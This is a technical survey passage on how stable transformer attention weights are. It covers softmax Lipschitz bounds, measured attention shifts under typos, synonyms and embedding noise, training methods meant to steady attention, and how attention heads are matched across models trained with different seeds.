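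## How a small change of input moves attention weights

Correcting a typo changes the vectors of the affected tokens, which changes the attention scores and then the weights. A small change in the scores can move only a small share of the attention weight. However, there is no general limit on how much a small change of input can move the scores, because that depends on the lengths of the vectors and on the head's query and key matrices.

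### From scores to weights

If $w_i$ is the weight of token $i$ and $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, the derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial s_j}=\begin{cases}w_i(1-w_i) & \text{if } i=j\\ -w_iw_j & \text{if } i\neq j\end{cases}\qquad\text{or, as a matrix,}\qquad J=\mathrm{diag}(w)-ww^\top$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(w)$ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (The trace that Ostmeier and colleagues used to detect wrong answers is the sum of the diagonal of $J$.) Raising one token's score raises its own weight and takes weight from the others in proportion to what they have. The effect on its own weight is greatest when the token has half the total, at a quarter of a unit of weight per unit of score. It almost vanishes when the weight is near 0 or 1.

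The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change of its input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant of the softmax is exactly 1/2. Many earlier papers had taken it to be 1, and one had given it as 1/4. The result holds whether one measures changes by straight-line distance, by the sum of absolute differences or by the largest single difference. For the sum of absolute differences, the constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of $J$. The absolute values in column $i$ add up to $2w_i(1-w_i)$, which is never more than 1/2.

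Nair also added small random numbers to the attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B computed on ordinary prompts, and recorded the largest magnification. On one set of 100 prompts, it was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. Trained models therefore have some rows that are about as sensitive as a row can be, but a maximum over a huge number of rows doesn't measure how common such rows are.

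For attention maps, the share of weight that moves is easier to interpret. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, proves that the absolute changes in the weights add up to no more than the largest change in any score. Total variation is half of that sum, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(w,w')\le\tfrac12\max_j\lvert s'_j-s_j\rvert$$

If no attention score changes by more than 0.2, at most a tenth of the attention weight can move. The proof also gives a slightly stronger limit, which is a quarter of the difference between the largest and smallest score changes, counting decreases as negative. If one score rises by 0.2 and the others stay the same, at most 0.05 of the weight can move.

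### The same change in two different rows

Suppose an edit adds 0.2 to the second of three scores. The effect depends heavily on what the scores were.

| Scores before | Weights before | Weights after | Weight moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 0 | 0.490, 0.444, 0.066 | 0.446, 0.493, 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.9909, 0.0067, 0.0025 | 0.9894, 0.0081, 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the first row, the scores are almost tied, and changing one score by 0.2 moves nearly as much weight as a change of that size can. In the second row, one score is clearly the highest, and the same change moves 34 times less weight.

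In the first row, the top two tokens also swap places, so Spearman's rho between the old and new weights is only 0.5. A heat map would now highlight a different word, although the KL divergence is only about 0.005. The swap may not affect the model much, since the head's output barely changes if the top two tokens have similar value vectors.

The ranking of tokens can therefore change even when there is a limit on how much weight moves. Tokens have the same order by weight as by score, so two of them swap places when an edit moves the lower score above the higher one. If 1,000 tokens have scores spread over a range of 10, neighbouring scores are about 0.01 apart on average, and a tiny change can reorder many of them. By contrast, in the row with scores 6, 1 and 0, the second score would have to rise by more than 5 to overtake the first.

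### From input to scores

A score is a product of two vectors, and both can change. If an edit changes the vector at the reading token by $\Delta_q$ and the vector at token $j$ by $\Delta_j$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_j=\frac{\Delta_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_j+x_q^\top W_{QK}\,\Delta_j+\Delta_q^\top W_{QK}\,\Delta_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each of the first two terms multiplies the change in one vector by the other vector, so the same small change has a larger effect when the other vector is long or when the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ has large entries.

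If a head's queries and keys are single numbers and it reads from two tokens with keys 1 and −1, changing the query from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the first token's weight from 0.45 to 0.55. With keys of 10 and −10, the same change raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.88, and with keys of 100 and −100, from almost 0 to almost 1. Larger keys make the change steeper still, so no single constant bounds how fast the weights change with the query across all inputs.

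Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved the corresponding result for the output of a head. They consider a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token and the head's output is a plain average. If its vector moves slightly away from zero, the scores start to differ, and they differ faster the more spread out the other tokens' vectors are. Because that spread has no limit, the output can change arbitrarily fast. They also designed a form of attention that does have a Lipschitz constant. It scores a pair of tokens by the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys.

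### Bounds for vectors of limited length

In practice the vectors can't grow without limit, because transformers rescale them before or after each attention layer. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, used this to derive a bound that does apply to real models. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens whose vectors have length at most $R$, and write $A$ for $W_{QK}/\sqrt{d_k}$. The Lipschitz constant of a head's output is then at most

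$$\sqrt3\,\lVert W_V\rVert\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound grows roughly with the square of $R$ and the square root of $n$.

Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for which the constant did grow like $\sqrt n$, with one vector set apart from $n-1$ identical ones. For passages of *Alice in Wonderland* with up to 100 tokens, they measured the local constant, which is the largest magnification of very small changes around one input. In BERT it grew more slowly, roughly like $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, a text 16 times as long would double the sensitivity, whereas $\sqrt n$ growth would quadruple it. In pretrained GPT-2 the constant could grow even faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the lengths of the model's vectors were related to the length of the text.

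This bound uses the sizes of the vectors and matrices but ignores the attention weights, so it can't distinguish a near tie from a clear winner. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, brought the weights back in. If $w_{(1)}$ and $w_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in a row, they prove that the softmax magnifies very small changes in that row's scores by at most

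$$g=w_{(1)}\,\bigl(1-w_{(1)}+w_{(2)}\bigr)$$

in straight-line distance. For the near tie in the table this gives 0.467, and for the row with a clear winner 0.016. The maximum of 1/2 occurs when two tokens share all the weight equally. In a large vision transformer, the formula was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier bound that used only the largest weight.

The value of $g$ is also small when attention is spread evenly. For 100 equal weights it is 0.01. This figure is a little misleading because straight-line distance makes many small changes look minor. Changing one score moves little of the weight, but coordinated changes to many scores can move much more. For example, raising half of the 100 scores by 0.2 and lowering the other half by 0.2 would move about 0.099 of the weight, which is almost the most that Lee's inequality allows.

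For the head as a whole, Yudin and colleagues bound the local constant by

$$\lVert W_V\rVert\Bigl(\lVert P\rVert+2\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert A\rVert\max_i\lVert J_i\rVert\Bigr)$$

where $X$ contains all the input vectors, $P$ is the attention pattern and $J_i$ is the softmax derivative for row $i$. The first term covers changes in what the head reads while the weights stay the same, and the second covers the shift in the weights. Because of the maximum, one nearly tied row is enough to raise the bound for the whole head.

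An attention sink can shrink one of the two terms while enlarging the other. If every row puts nearly all its weight on the same token, the second term shrinks towards zero. But $\lVert P\rVert$ approaches $\sqrt n$, because a change in that token's value vector would reach every position. A head can therefore have very stable attention weights but an unstable output. In a model with a causal mask, edits later in the text can't change the first token's vector, so most edits leave the usual sink unchanged.

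### Random noise on every token

These bounds concern the worst possible change. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, study the average effect of random noise on all tokens at once. They start from an input $X$ of random numbers and mix in fresh random numbers $Z$:

$$Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

With $\rho=1$ there is no noise, and with $\rho=0$ the two inputs, $X$ and $Y$, are unrelated. The noise stability of an output is the average product of its values on $X$ and $Y$. Haris and colleagues compute it for one attention layer as the number of entries in each vector grows without limit.

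The result depends on the query-key matrix. If this matrix is the identity, the score between two tokens is their dot product. A token's dot product with itself is far larger than with any other token, so every token attends to itself and noise doesn't change the pattern. The stability of the output falls only in proportion to $\rho$.

If the entries of the query-key matrix are random, each token still attends to a single token, but which one is random. The stability is then proportional to $\rho\cdot s(\rho)$, where $s(\rho)$ is the probability that a token attends to the same token before and after the noise is added. When it attends to a different token, the two outputs are unrelated and add nothing to the average.

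Each score is a product of two noisy vectors, so the scores before and after have a correlation of only $\rho^2$. With two tokens to choose from, the formula for $s$ reduces to

$$s(\rho)=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin(\rho^2)$$

At $\rho=0.99$, where the noise is about a seventh as long as the original vector, the same token gets the largest attention weight 94% of the time. At $\rho=0.9$ this falls to 80%. With more tokens, the top token changes more often. After the noise, some rows in a heat map of such a layer would look exactly the same and others completely different, with very few in between.

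The random case is meant to model a layer before training, but it is an extreme case. Its random entries are so large that the differences between scores grow with the length of the vectors, so one token gets all the attention. Developers usually start training with much smaller entries, which leave attention more spread out. The theorems also leave out the causal mask, the skip connections and the rescaling of vectors. The mechanism still carries over: when attention is sharply peaked, its stability depends on whether the same token keeps the highest score.

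### Entropy and the largest possible shift

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that the lower an attention layer's minimum entropy across all inputs, the further apart two of its attention patterns can be.

If a layer's attention entropy cannot fall below some minimum, raising that minimum reduces the set of patterns the layer can produce, so the largest distance between any two of them cannot grow. With two tokens and a minimum entropy of 0.5, the most uneven rows are about (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so at most 0.6 of the weight can move. With a minimum of 0.1, up to 0.96 can move. As the minimum approaches the entropy of a uniform row, the largest possible shift goes to zero.

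The proof sets an upper limit on the shift but does not show how large a change of input would be needed to reach that limit. A layer may be able to produce two patterns even if no small edit to the input turns one into the other.

Mehrpanah and colleagues link the ceiling to training using a result by Zhai and colleagues (2023) that the minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially as the query-key matrix grows. They trained vision transformers from scratch on a small set of photographs and found that higher learning rates produced larger query-key matrices and lower entropy. They then searched for small pixel changes that altered the attention map as much as possible while largely preserving the prediction. Layers whose attention was further from uniform were more sensitive to these attacks. The pattern evidently has exceptions, because in the paper's example images, the map from the model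 with the higher learning rate changed less under attack than the map from the other model.

These models also had unusually diffuse attention. Attention spread evenly over their 197 tokens has an entropy of 5.28, and at the lowest learning rate every layer averaged about 5.3 after rounding. At the highest learning rate, the layer averages were between 4.0 and 4.9, equivalent to an even split among 55 to 134 tokens. Many heads in language models put most of their weight on one token, so it is uncertain whether the same trend holds in those models.

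To test whether normalisation was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with kernelised attention. This applies a fixed function $\phi$ to each entry of the query and the key and uses $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ as the weight, without dividing by the row's total. With one choice of $\phi$, a higher learning rate now made the attention maps more robust, as it had for gradient-based explanations. Other choices worked less well. The replacement also removed the exponential, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the total.

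Kernelised attention has two drawbacks as a fix for heat maps. The weights no longer sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares of attention, and a developer can't add it to a pretrained model without retraining. Dividing all the scores by a number above 1 before the softmax, known as raising the temperature, would also make attention steadier, but only by making the map more uniform and less informative.

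### Why peaked attention can be both steady and fragile

The row of scores 6, 1 and 0 had very low entropy and its attention weights hardly moved, which seems to conflict with the entropy result. However, that example fixed the change in the scores at 0.2. When a head has a larger query-key matrix, its attention is more peaked, but the same change of input also changes its scores more.

Multiplying the query-key matrix by a constant multiplies both the scores and their changes by the same constant. The table shows how much weight the same edit moves in the two example rows at different scales of the matrix.

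| Query-key matrix multiplied by | Near tie (2.0, 1.9, 0) | Clear winner (6, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.0070 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.149 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 | 0.462 | practically 0 |

In the near tie, the edit puts the second token ahead of the first. A larger matrix widens the leading token's lead both before and after the edit, so the edit moves more weight from the first token to the second. In the other row, the first token stays far ahead, and a larger matrix only widens its lead. Large query-key weights therefore cause most small edits to have little effect on attention weights and a few to change them drastically.

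This also explains how a head can have a low local constant on almost every input and still allow large shifts. Castin and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole layer. If every token has a unique highest-scoring token to attend to, scaling up all the vectors eventually makes the weights stop responding to very small changes. This fails only at exact ties, which almost never occur among real-valued scores. Near ties do occur, but as the scores grow, the gap between the top scores in a row must be smaller for the row to count as a near tie.

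### What the bounds leave open for trained models

For real models, the guarantees are too weak to be of much use. Measurements by Castin and colleagues in GPT-2 and BERT imply that $\lVert A\rVert R^2$ is at least of the order of 100 to 1,000. Even at the lower end of that range, if an edit changed every vector by 1% of $R$, the formula for $\Delta s_j$ would allow a score to change by about 2, and Lee's inequality would then allow all of the attention weight to move.

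A shift that large would require the change to point in exactly the direction that moves the weights most. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, and a random change to such a vector typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction. Edits to a text are neither random nor chosen to maximise the shift, so their effect could lie anywhere between these two cases.

Edits to text are also not small in the sense that the derivatives require. Replacing a word can change its embedding by as much as the vector's own length, even if the meaning stays almost the same. A local constant is therefore of little use at that position. It is more relevant to the other tokens, whose vectors change only through the outputs of earlier heads. If a typo changes the number of tokens, these bounds don't directly apply, because they compare inputs of the same length.

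Bounds on a whole network get looser with depth, because the usual method multiplies the constants of its layers. If each of 32 layers could double a change, the product would be over four billion, although a real edit is unlikely to be magnified fully at every step. Averages are also hard to extend to deep networks. Haris and colleagues combined their single-layer formulas to predict the noise stability of a deep transformer. For layers that shrink their outputs, they predicted that stability would settle at a level above zero. In their simulations it fell to zero, partly because the outputs kept getting smaller.

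## How much attention moves under typos, synonyms and noise

Theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how far an ordinary edit will move attention, so researchers have to measure it. The measurements cover quite different models and edits. In several, the output changes a lot while attention hardly moves, or the other way round.

### Synonyms and embedding noise

*SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of an encoder, much like the models in the 2019 dispute. The encoder was either a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, or BERT. Even with BERT, the study measured attention only in the added layer, not in BERT's own heads.

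Their lead example changes two words, turning "This film is just plain horrible" into "This movie is just plain terrible". The ordinary model's prediction went from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. The JS divergence between the two rows of attention was 0.012, less than 2% of its maximum of 0.693. At most 15.5% of the attention weight moved, by the inequality between JS divergence and total variation.

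This example mainly shows an unstable prediction, although Hu and colleagues present it as a case of unstable attention. The shift in attention weights is very unlikely to have caused the flip. In these models, the log-odds of a verdict (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) is a weighted average of the log-odds that each word's hidden state would give alone. The edit changed the verdict's log-odds by about 7.3. Moving 15.5% of the weight could do that only if the hidden states' own log-odds spanned a range of at least 47, whereas the original, almost certain verdict had log-odds of only 6.9. The synonyms must therefore have changed the hidden states themselves, while attention stayed on nearly the same positions.

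The heat map could still look different, because a small shift can reverse the ranking of two words with nearly equal weights. The paper also reports a total variation of 0.230 between the two outputs, although its definition gives 0.59.

Averages over whole datasets differ greatly from this example. The table gives the JS divergence of attention for the BERT version. "Noise" means random numbers added to the embedding of one token, and the paper calls the size of this noise the radius.

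| Training and change of input | Emotion in tweets | SST (film reviews) | Hate speech | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, noise of 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Ordinary, noise of 0.05 | 0.193 | 0.008 | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, one synonym | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.491 | 0.585 |
| Adversarial training on word embeddings, noise of 0.001 | 0.085 | 0.267 | 0.170 | 0.510 |
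| Adversarial training on attention, noise of 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| SEAT, noise of 0.001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

If the synonym figures are right, replacing one word moved at least 45% of the attention weight on SST and 91% on the emotion data. This is surprisingly large compared with the lead example, where two synonyms moved at most 15.5%. Misaligned tokens may explain part of the difference, if some synonyms split into more pieces than the words they replaced. The words in the lead example ("film", "movie", "horrible" and "terrible") are common and probably stay whole.

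There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper's figures. For ordinary BERT on SST with noise of 0.01, one table gives a divergence of 0.004 and another gives 0.140. Many of the total variation figures for outputs exceed 1, which is impossible under the paper's definition. The synonym results for the other training methods are identical to those for embedding noise of 0.05, so the paper doesn't reliably compare how the methods perform under synonym substitution.

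### Training attention to be steadier

Two of the rows in the table come from attempts to fix the problem in training. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied adversarial training to attention, using the same kind of recurrent model as Jain and Wallace. At each training step, they compute how the model's loss would change with each attention score, and collect these gradients in a vector $g$. They then add the change

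$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

to the scores, which is approximately the most harmful change of length $\epsilon$, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. A second version builds the harmful change out of the differences between the scores of words in the same sentence, which is meant to sharpen the contrast between them.

The second version gave the best predictions on nine of ten tasks, and its attention agreed more closely with gradient-based importance on all ten. But this training doesn't require the attention weights to stay the same when the text changes. Hu and colleagues tested their own implementation of it with noise of 0.001. In simple recurrent networks, attention trained this way moved more than ordinary attention on all four datasets. On Rotten Tomatoes, the divergence was 0.068, compared with 0.008 for ordinary attention. In LSTMs, it moved more on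 three datasets and slightly less on the hate speech data (0.057 against 0.060).

SEAT, which stands for "stable and explainable attention", looks for a replacement $\tilde w$ for the ordinary weights $w$ by minimising

$$D(\hat y_{\tilde w},\hat y_w)+\lambda_1\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R}D(\hat y_{\tilde w},\hat y_{\tilde w+\delta})+\lambda_2\,L_k(w,\tilde w)$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction made with a given set of weights and $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. The first term keeps the prediction close to the original one. The second penalises any change in the prediction when someone nudges the new weights by an amount $\delta$ of length up to $R$. The third keeps the new weights close to the old ones on the seven words with the most attention in each row.

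This lowers accuracy only slightly. With BERT on SST, F1 was 0.907, compared with 0.912 for ordinary attention. Removing the most-attended words also had a much larger effect than before, with comprehensiveness (the resulting drop in predicted probability) rising from 0.003 to 0.497. However, some of the paper's comprehensiveness scores for recurrent networks exceed 6, and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the evidence for this larger effect is weaker than it would otherwise be.

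The more serious problem is that the second term trains the model to keep its prediction the same when attention changes. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as a prediction that does not change even with an unlimited $R$. In a model that reached this ideal, attention would not influence the output, and the reweighting claim would be false for every text. Tutek and Šnajder wanted the opposite, predictions that change under different weights.

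SEAT's weights must also differ somewhat from the ordinary attention weights they replace. With noise of 0.05 on the emotion data, at least 28% of the ordinary weight moved on average, while SEAT's weights hardly moved. SEAT's weights therefore can't match the ordinary ones both with and without noise, and must differ from them by at least 14%, averaged over the original and noisy inputs.

### Misspelt words

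In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues studied the heads of ten language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token. One typo lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and to 95% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

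A typo often adds a token. For example, "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". To separate the effect of the misspelling from that of the extra token, Tsuji and colleagues also fed each model the correct spelling split into the same number of tokens, such as "y" and "oung".

They measured how concentrated each row of attention was by its KL divergence from a uniform row, and corrected for length by dividing it by the maximum for a row of that length. If $c$ is a head's resulting score on each version of the texts, its response to typos is

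$$\Delta=c_{\text{typo}}-\max(c_{\text{clean}},\,c_{\text{split}})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means attention is more concentrated with the typo than in either control. The average $\Delta$ over heads was between −0.003 and −0.005 in every model, and the most negative heads had values about ten times as large in magnitude as the most positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads deal with typos by attending more widely.

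The formula favours that conclusion, however, because it subtracts the larger of the two controls. Suppose a head scores 0.500 on the clean text, 0.490 on the split text and 0.495 with the typo. The typo score is midway between the controls, but $\Delta$ is −0.005, about the size of the averages in the paper. A head that responds only to the splitting, scoring 0.50 on the clean text and 0.45 on the other two, gets −0.05 and would look like a typo head. To show that the misspelling itself spreads attention, one would have to subtract the smaller control.

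Like other measures of concentration, this one ignores which tokens receive the weight. So the study measures how much more or less concentrated a typo makes the attention rows, not how much weight the typo moves.

Ablation gave mixed results. In the smallest Gemma 2, removing the 1.5% of heads with the largest responses to typos lowered accuracy on misspelt definitions to 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the same number of random heads. In the largest, accuracy was 0.67 after removing the typo heads but fell to 0.33 after removing random ones. Each comparison used only one random set, whereas Huang used 1,000. Removing the typo heads also damaged answers to correctly spelt definitions, so their role isn't specific to typos. Tsuji and colleagues add that their method can't separate heads that repair a typo from heads that the typo has disrupted.

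### Longer prompts, compared in segments

A paraphrase changes too many tokens for a comparison word by word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, propose comparing larger units, such as clauses. If $g_u$ is a segment of the output, $s_m$ is a segment of the input and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from output token $i$ to input token $j$, the attention between the segments is

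$$C_{um}=\frac{1}{|g_u|}\sum_{i\in g_u}\sum_{j\in s_m}w_{ij}$$

Grouping tokens into segments gives each output segment a row of weights over the input segments. The JS divergence between the rows for the clean and altered prompts measures how far attention has shifted. In training, the model processes the same reference summary after both prompts, so the output segments line up. The input segments must also correspond, which is a problem if a paraphrase merges two sentences. Grouping also hides any movement within a segment. If a head shifts its attention from "not" to "guilty" in the same segment, the divergence is zero.

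To separate the effect of attention from the effect of changed content, Li and colleagues approximate the vector that a head produces for an output segment as a weighted average of the mean value vectors $\bar v_m$ of the input segments. With primes marking the altered prompt, the change in this vector is

$$\Delta z_u\approx\sum_m (C'_{um}-C_{um})\,\bar v_m+\sum_m C'_{um}\,(\bar v'_m-\bar v_m)$$

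The first sum is the effect of shifted attention, and the second is the effect of changes in what the head reads. Li and colleagues therefore describe attention as only one source of drift in the output, and as a diagnostic rather than a full causal explanation.

This formula doesn't determine a unique share for attention. Suppose two input segments have values 1 and 0 and weights 0.7 and 0.3, and an edit changes the first value to 0.6 and both weights to 0.5. The output falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The formula attributes 0.2 of this fall, or half, to attention. An equally valid version, which uses the new values in the first sum and the old weights in the second, attributes 0.12, or 30%. In deeper layers, some of the change in the values is due to shifted attention in earlier layers, so a small share in one layer wouldn't show that attention mattered little overall.

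Li and colleagues use this analysis to motivate a training method for LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. They penalise large additions to the query and key matrices, as an easily computed substitute for limiting shifts in attention, and differences in meaning between the outputs for clean and altered prompts. After this training, typos and synonyms changed news summaries by BART, an older transformer, by 0.07 on a scale based on semantic similarity, while paraphrases changed them by 0.45.

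Smaller changes to the added matrices didn't always go with steadier outputs. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on medical articles, the paper's measure of how far these matrices had moved was 58 for its own method and 462 for the rival method SMART. Yet the summaries changed slightly more with the paper's method (0.55 against 0.49, averaged over the kinds of edit).

The largest language model in any of these studies has 32 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. None of the studies measured the leading 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose attention weights outsiders can't inspect. They also didn't measure the largest open-weight models, although anyone with enough hardware could extract those models' attention weights.

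### Brain signals and images

With recordings and images, researchers can add noise without changing the number of tokens. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify EEG, electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They extracted attention maps from the two most accurate models, REVE and NeuroRVQ, and added white noise to every channel. At the −5 decibel level, the noise has about three times the power of the signal.

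REVE's attention became nearly uniform across the scalp at this level, while NeuroRVQ's stayed more stable. But their accuracy fell by almost the same amount, averaging 20.1 percentage points for REVE and 19.6 for NeuroRVQ over eight datasets. A hospital that took steady attention as a sign of robustness would have trusted NeuroRVQ too much.

The maps are averages over heads, time points and many recordings, and the comparison is visual. REVE's uniform map could therefore mean that every row had become flat, or that each row still had a sharp peak but at an electrode that varied between recordings, so the peaks averaged out. A row-by-row divergence would be large in both cases, but the entropy of individual rows would distinguish them.

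In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 photographs. Attention rollout multiplies attention patterns through the layers, and they could apply it to only one of their models, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows some of the results for that model.

| Method | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is steadier) | Concentration of the map | Hits on the object | Faithfulness estimate |
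|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.64 | −0.120 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.186 | 0.023 | 0.73 | 0.089 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.699 | 0.406 | 0.85 | −0.034 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.692 | 0.83 | −0.025 |
| Grad-CAM (gradients and activations) | 1.939 | 0.706 | 0.93 | 0.013 |

"Hits" is the share of images in which the map's highest point lies inside a box around the object. Rollout was the steadiest of the 13 methods, but its 64% hit rate is barely better than the 61% expected from a random point. Its map is also nearly flat, and a map that is much the same for every image will be steady under small changes whether or not it reflects what the model used.

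The faithfulness estimate measures how well a map's values agree with the change in output when the researchers remove parts of the image. Rollout had the lowest value of the 13 methods, which suggests that it is not very faithful. But Nishankar and colleagues regard this measure as inconclusive because its rankings of methods were not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several measures. RISE was the second-steadiest method and had an even flatter map, yet it had the highest faithfulness estimate on this model, so on this evidence steadiness doesn't predict faithfulness.

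### Reading attention and output together

A measurement of attention under an edit is much easier to interpret alongside the change in output. There are four combinations.

| Attention | Output | Example | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | SEAT under noise | The model still relies on the same tokens, or the map hardly depends on the input |
| Stays | Moves | "Film" and "horrible" replaced by synonyms | The content at the attended positions changed, or the change came through parts of the model that the map leaves out |
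| Moves | Stays | BERT after adversarial training on word embeddings | The weights had little effect, or the model reached the same answer another way |
| Moves | Moves | REVE under strong noise | The shift in attention changed the output, or the noise changed both separately |

When an edit changes neither the attention map nor the prediction, a good next step is to try an edit that should change the prediction. If replacing "horrible" with "wonderful" reverses the verdict of a model with a single attention layer but leaves its attention map unchanged, the map can't explain why the verdict changed. It may still correctly show that the model read from that position both times.

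A shift in attention doesn't prove that an attention map is unfaithful, either. When researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the head whose weight fell was responding to a real change in content. A faithful map should change when the way the model reaches its output changes, even if the output stays the same.

Running the new text with the old attention weights tests whether a shift in attention was necessary for a change in output. If the old text with the new weights gives the new output, the shift was sufficient by itself. When a typo adds a token, the old rows no longer fit the new text. The experimenter can solve this with the control used by Tsuji and colleagues, a correctly spelt word split into the same number of pieces as the misspelt one. Its rows have the right length to be exchanged with those from the misspelt text.

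## What attention comparisons show about differences between models

Attention patterns can also differ between models given the same text. Researchers compare models that differ in random seed, size, training or compression, usually to find out whether the models work the same way. The result depends heavily on how they match the heads of one model to those of another.

### Making two models comparable

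Comparing attention between two models requires that both read the same prompts and that their rows of attention weights cover the same units. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* compares whole words, and when the attending word is split into several tokens, it averages their rows. It also drops the start marker and rescales each row to sum to 1.

Heads are harder to match between models because their numbering is arbitrary. Models that descend from the same trained model are an exception, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) does not reorder the heads.

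For models trained separately, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, match heads by similarity. They choose one training run $m$ as an anchor and compare each of its heads $h$ with every head $j$ in the same layer of another run $n$. For each prompt $p$, they flatten the two attention patterns into long vectors and take the cosine. They average this over the set of prompts $\mathcal P$, keep the best match, and average the best matches over the other $N-1$ runs:

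$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\bigl(A^m_h(p),\,A^n_j(p)\bigr)$$

A score of 1 means every other run has a head with exactly the same patterns. The method doesn't match heads one-to-one, so several anchor heads can match the same head in the other model. The table gives invented similarities between two heads of model A and two of model B.

| | B, head 1 | B, head 2 |
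|---|---|---|
| A, head 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| A, head 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Both heads of A match head 2 of B, so the average score is 0.90. If each head of B could be used only once, the best pairing would average 0.675, and the lower score would reveal that A's second head has no good counterpart. Allowing heads to share a match can never give a lower average than one-to-one pairing, so these scores are biased towards similarity.

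Comparing attention between models also requires matching their layers. Bali and colleagues compare the same layer in each run, and in a second version they let a head match any head in any layer. Layers don't match one-to-one in models of different depths, so *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* divides each model's layers into four quarters and compares corresponding quarters.

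The paper's reference for what counts as a large divergence comes from two nearly identical versions of Vicuna 13B, a chat model. The two models in a reference pair should differ in everything except the factor under study, and this pair does so for only some of the paper's comparisons.

### The same design with a different seed

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models from scratch, in 26 configurations. They trained each of the 24 configurations with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and each of the two 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small 5 times. Then they compared attention on 100 short prompts.

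In one 8-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Most of the deeper configurations had a similar dip, with the least stable layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches were still in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

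Seeds also affect older models. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) found that 40–60% of the most important units in an explanation differed between seeds in recurrent and convolutional classifiers.

The score of 0.70 is hard to interpret because of the attention sink. If two heads each put 60% of a row's attention on the first token, and each puts the rest on a single word that the other ignores, the cosine between their rows is 0.69, although the rows overlap only on the first token. The models' configuration adds a start token to each prompt by default, and Bali and colleagues don't report how much attention it received.

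The sink probably doesn't explain the dip, though. In larger models, sinks are weak in the first layers and strong afterwards, so they would raise the middle layers' scores more than the first layers' scores. If the small models follow this pattern, their middle layers are even less alike than their scores make them appear. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show whether the sink causes the dip.

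Another explanation for the dip is that heads in the same layer are more alike in some layers than in others. Bali and colleagues compared the heads within one model and found that they were much alike in early and late layers and most distinct in the middle layers. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, any of them will closely match a head from another run. The first layer may therefore score high because its heads are so alike. Subtracting the score of a randomly chosen head in the same layer would correct for this.

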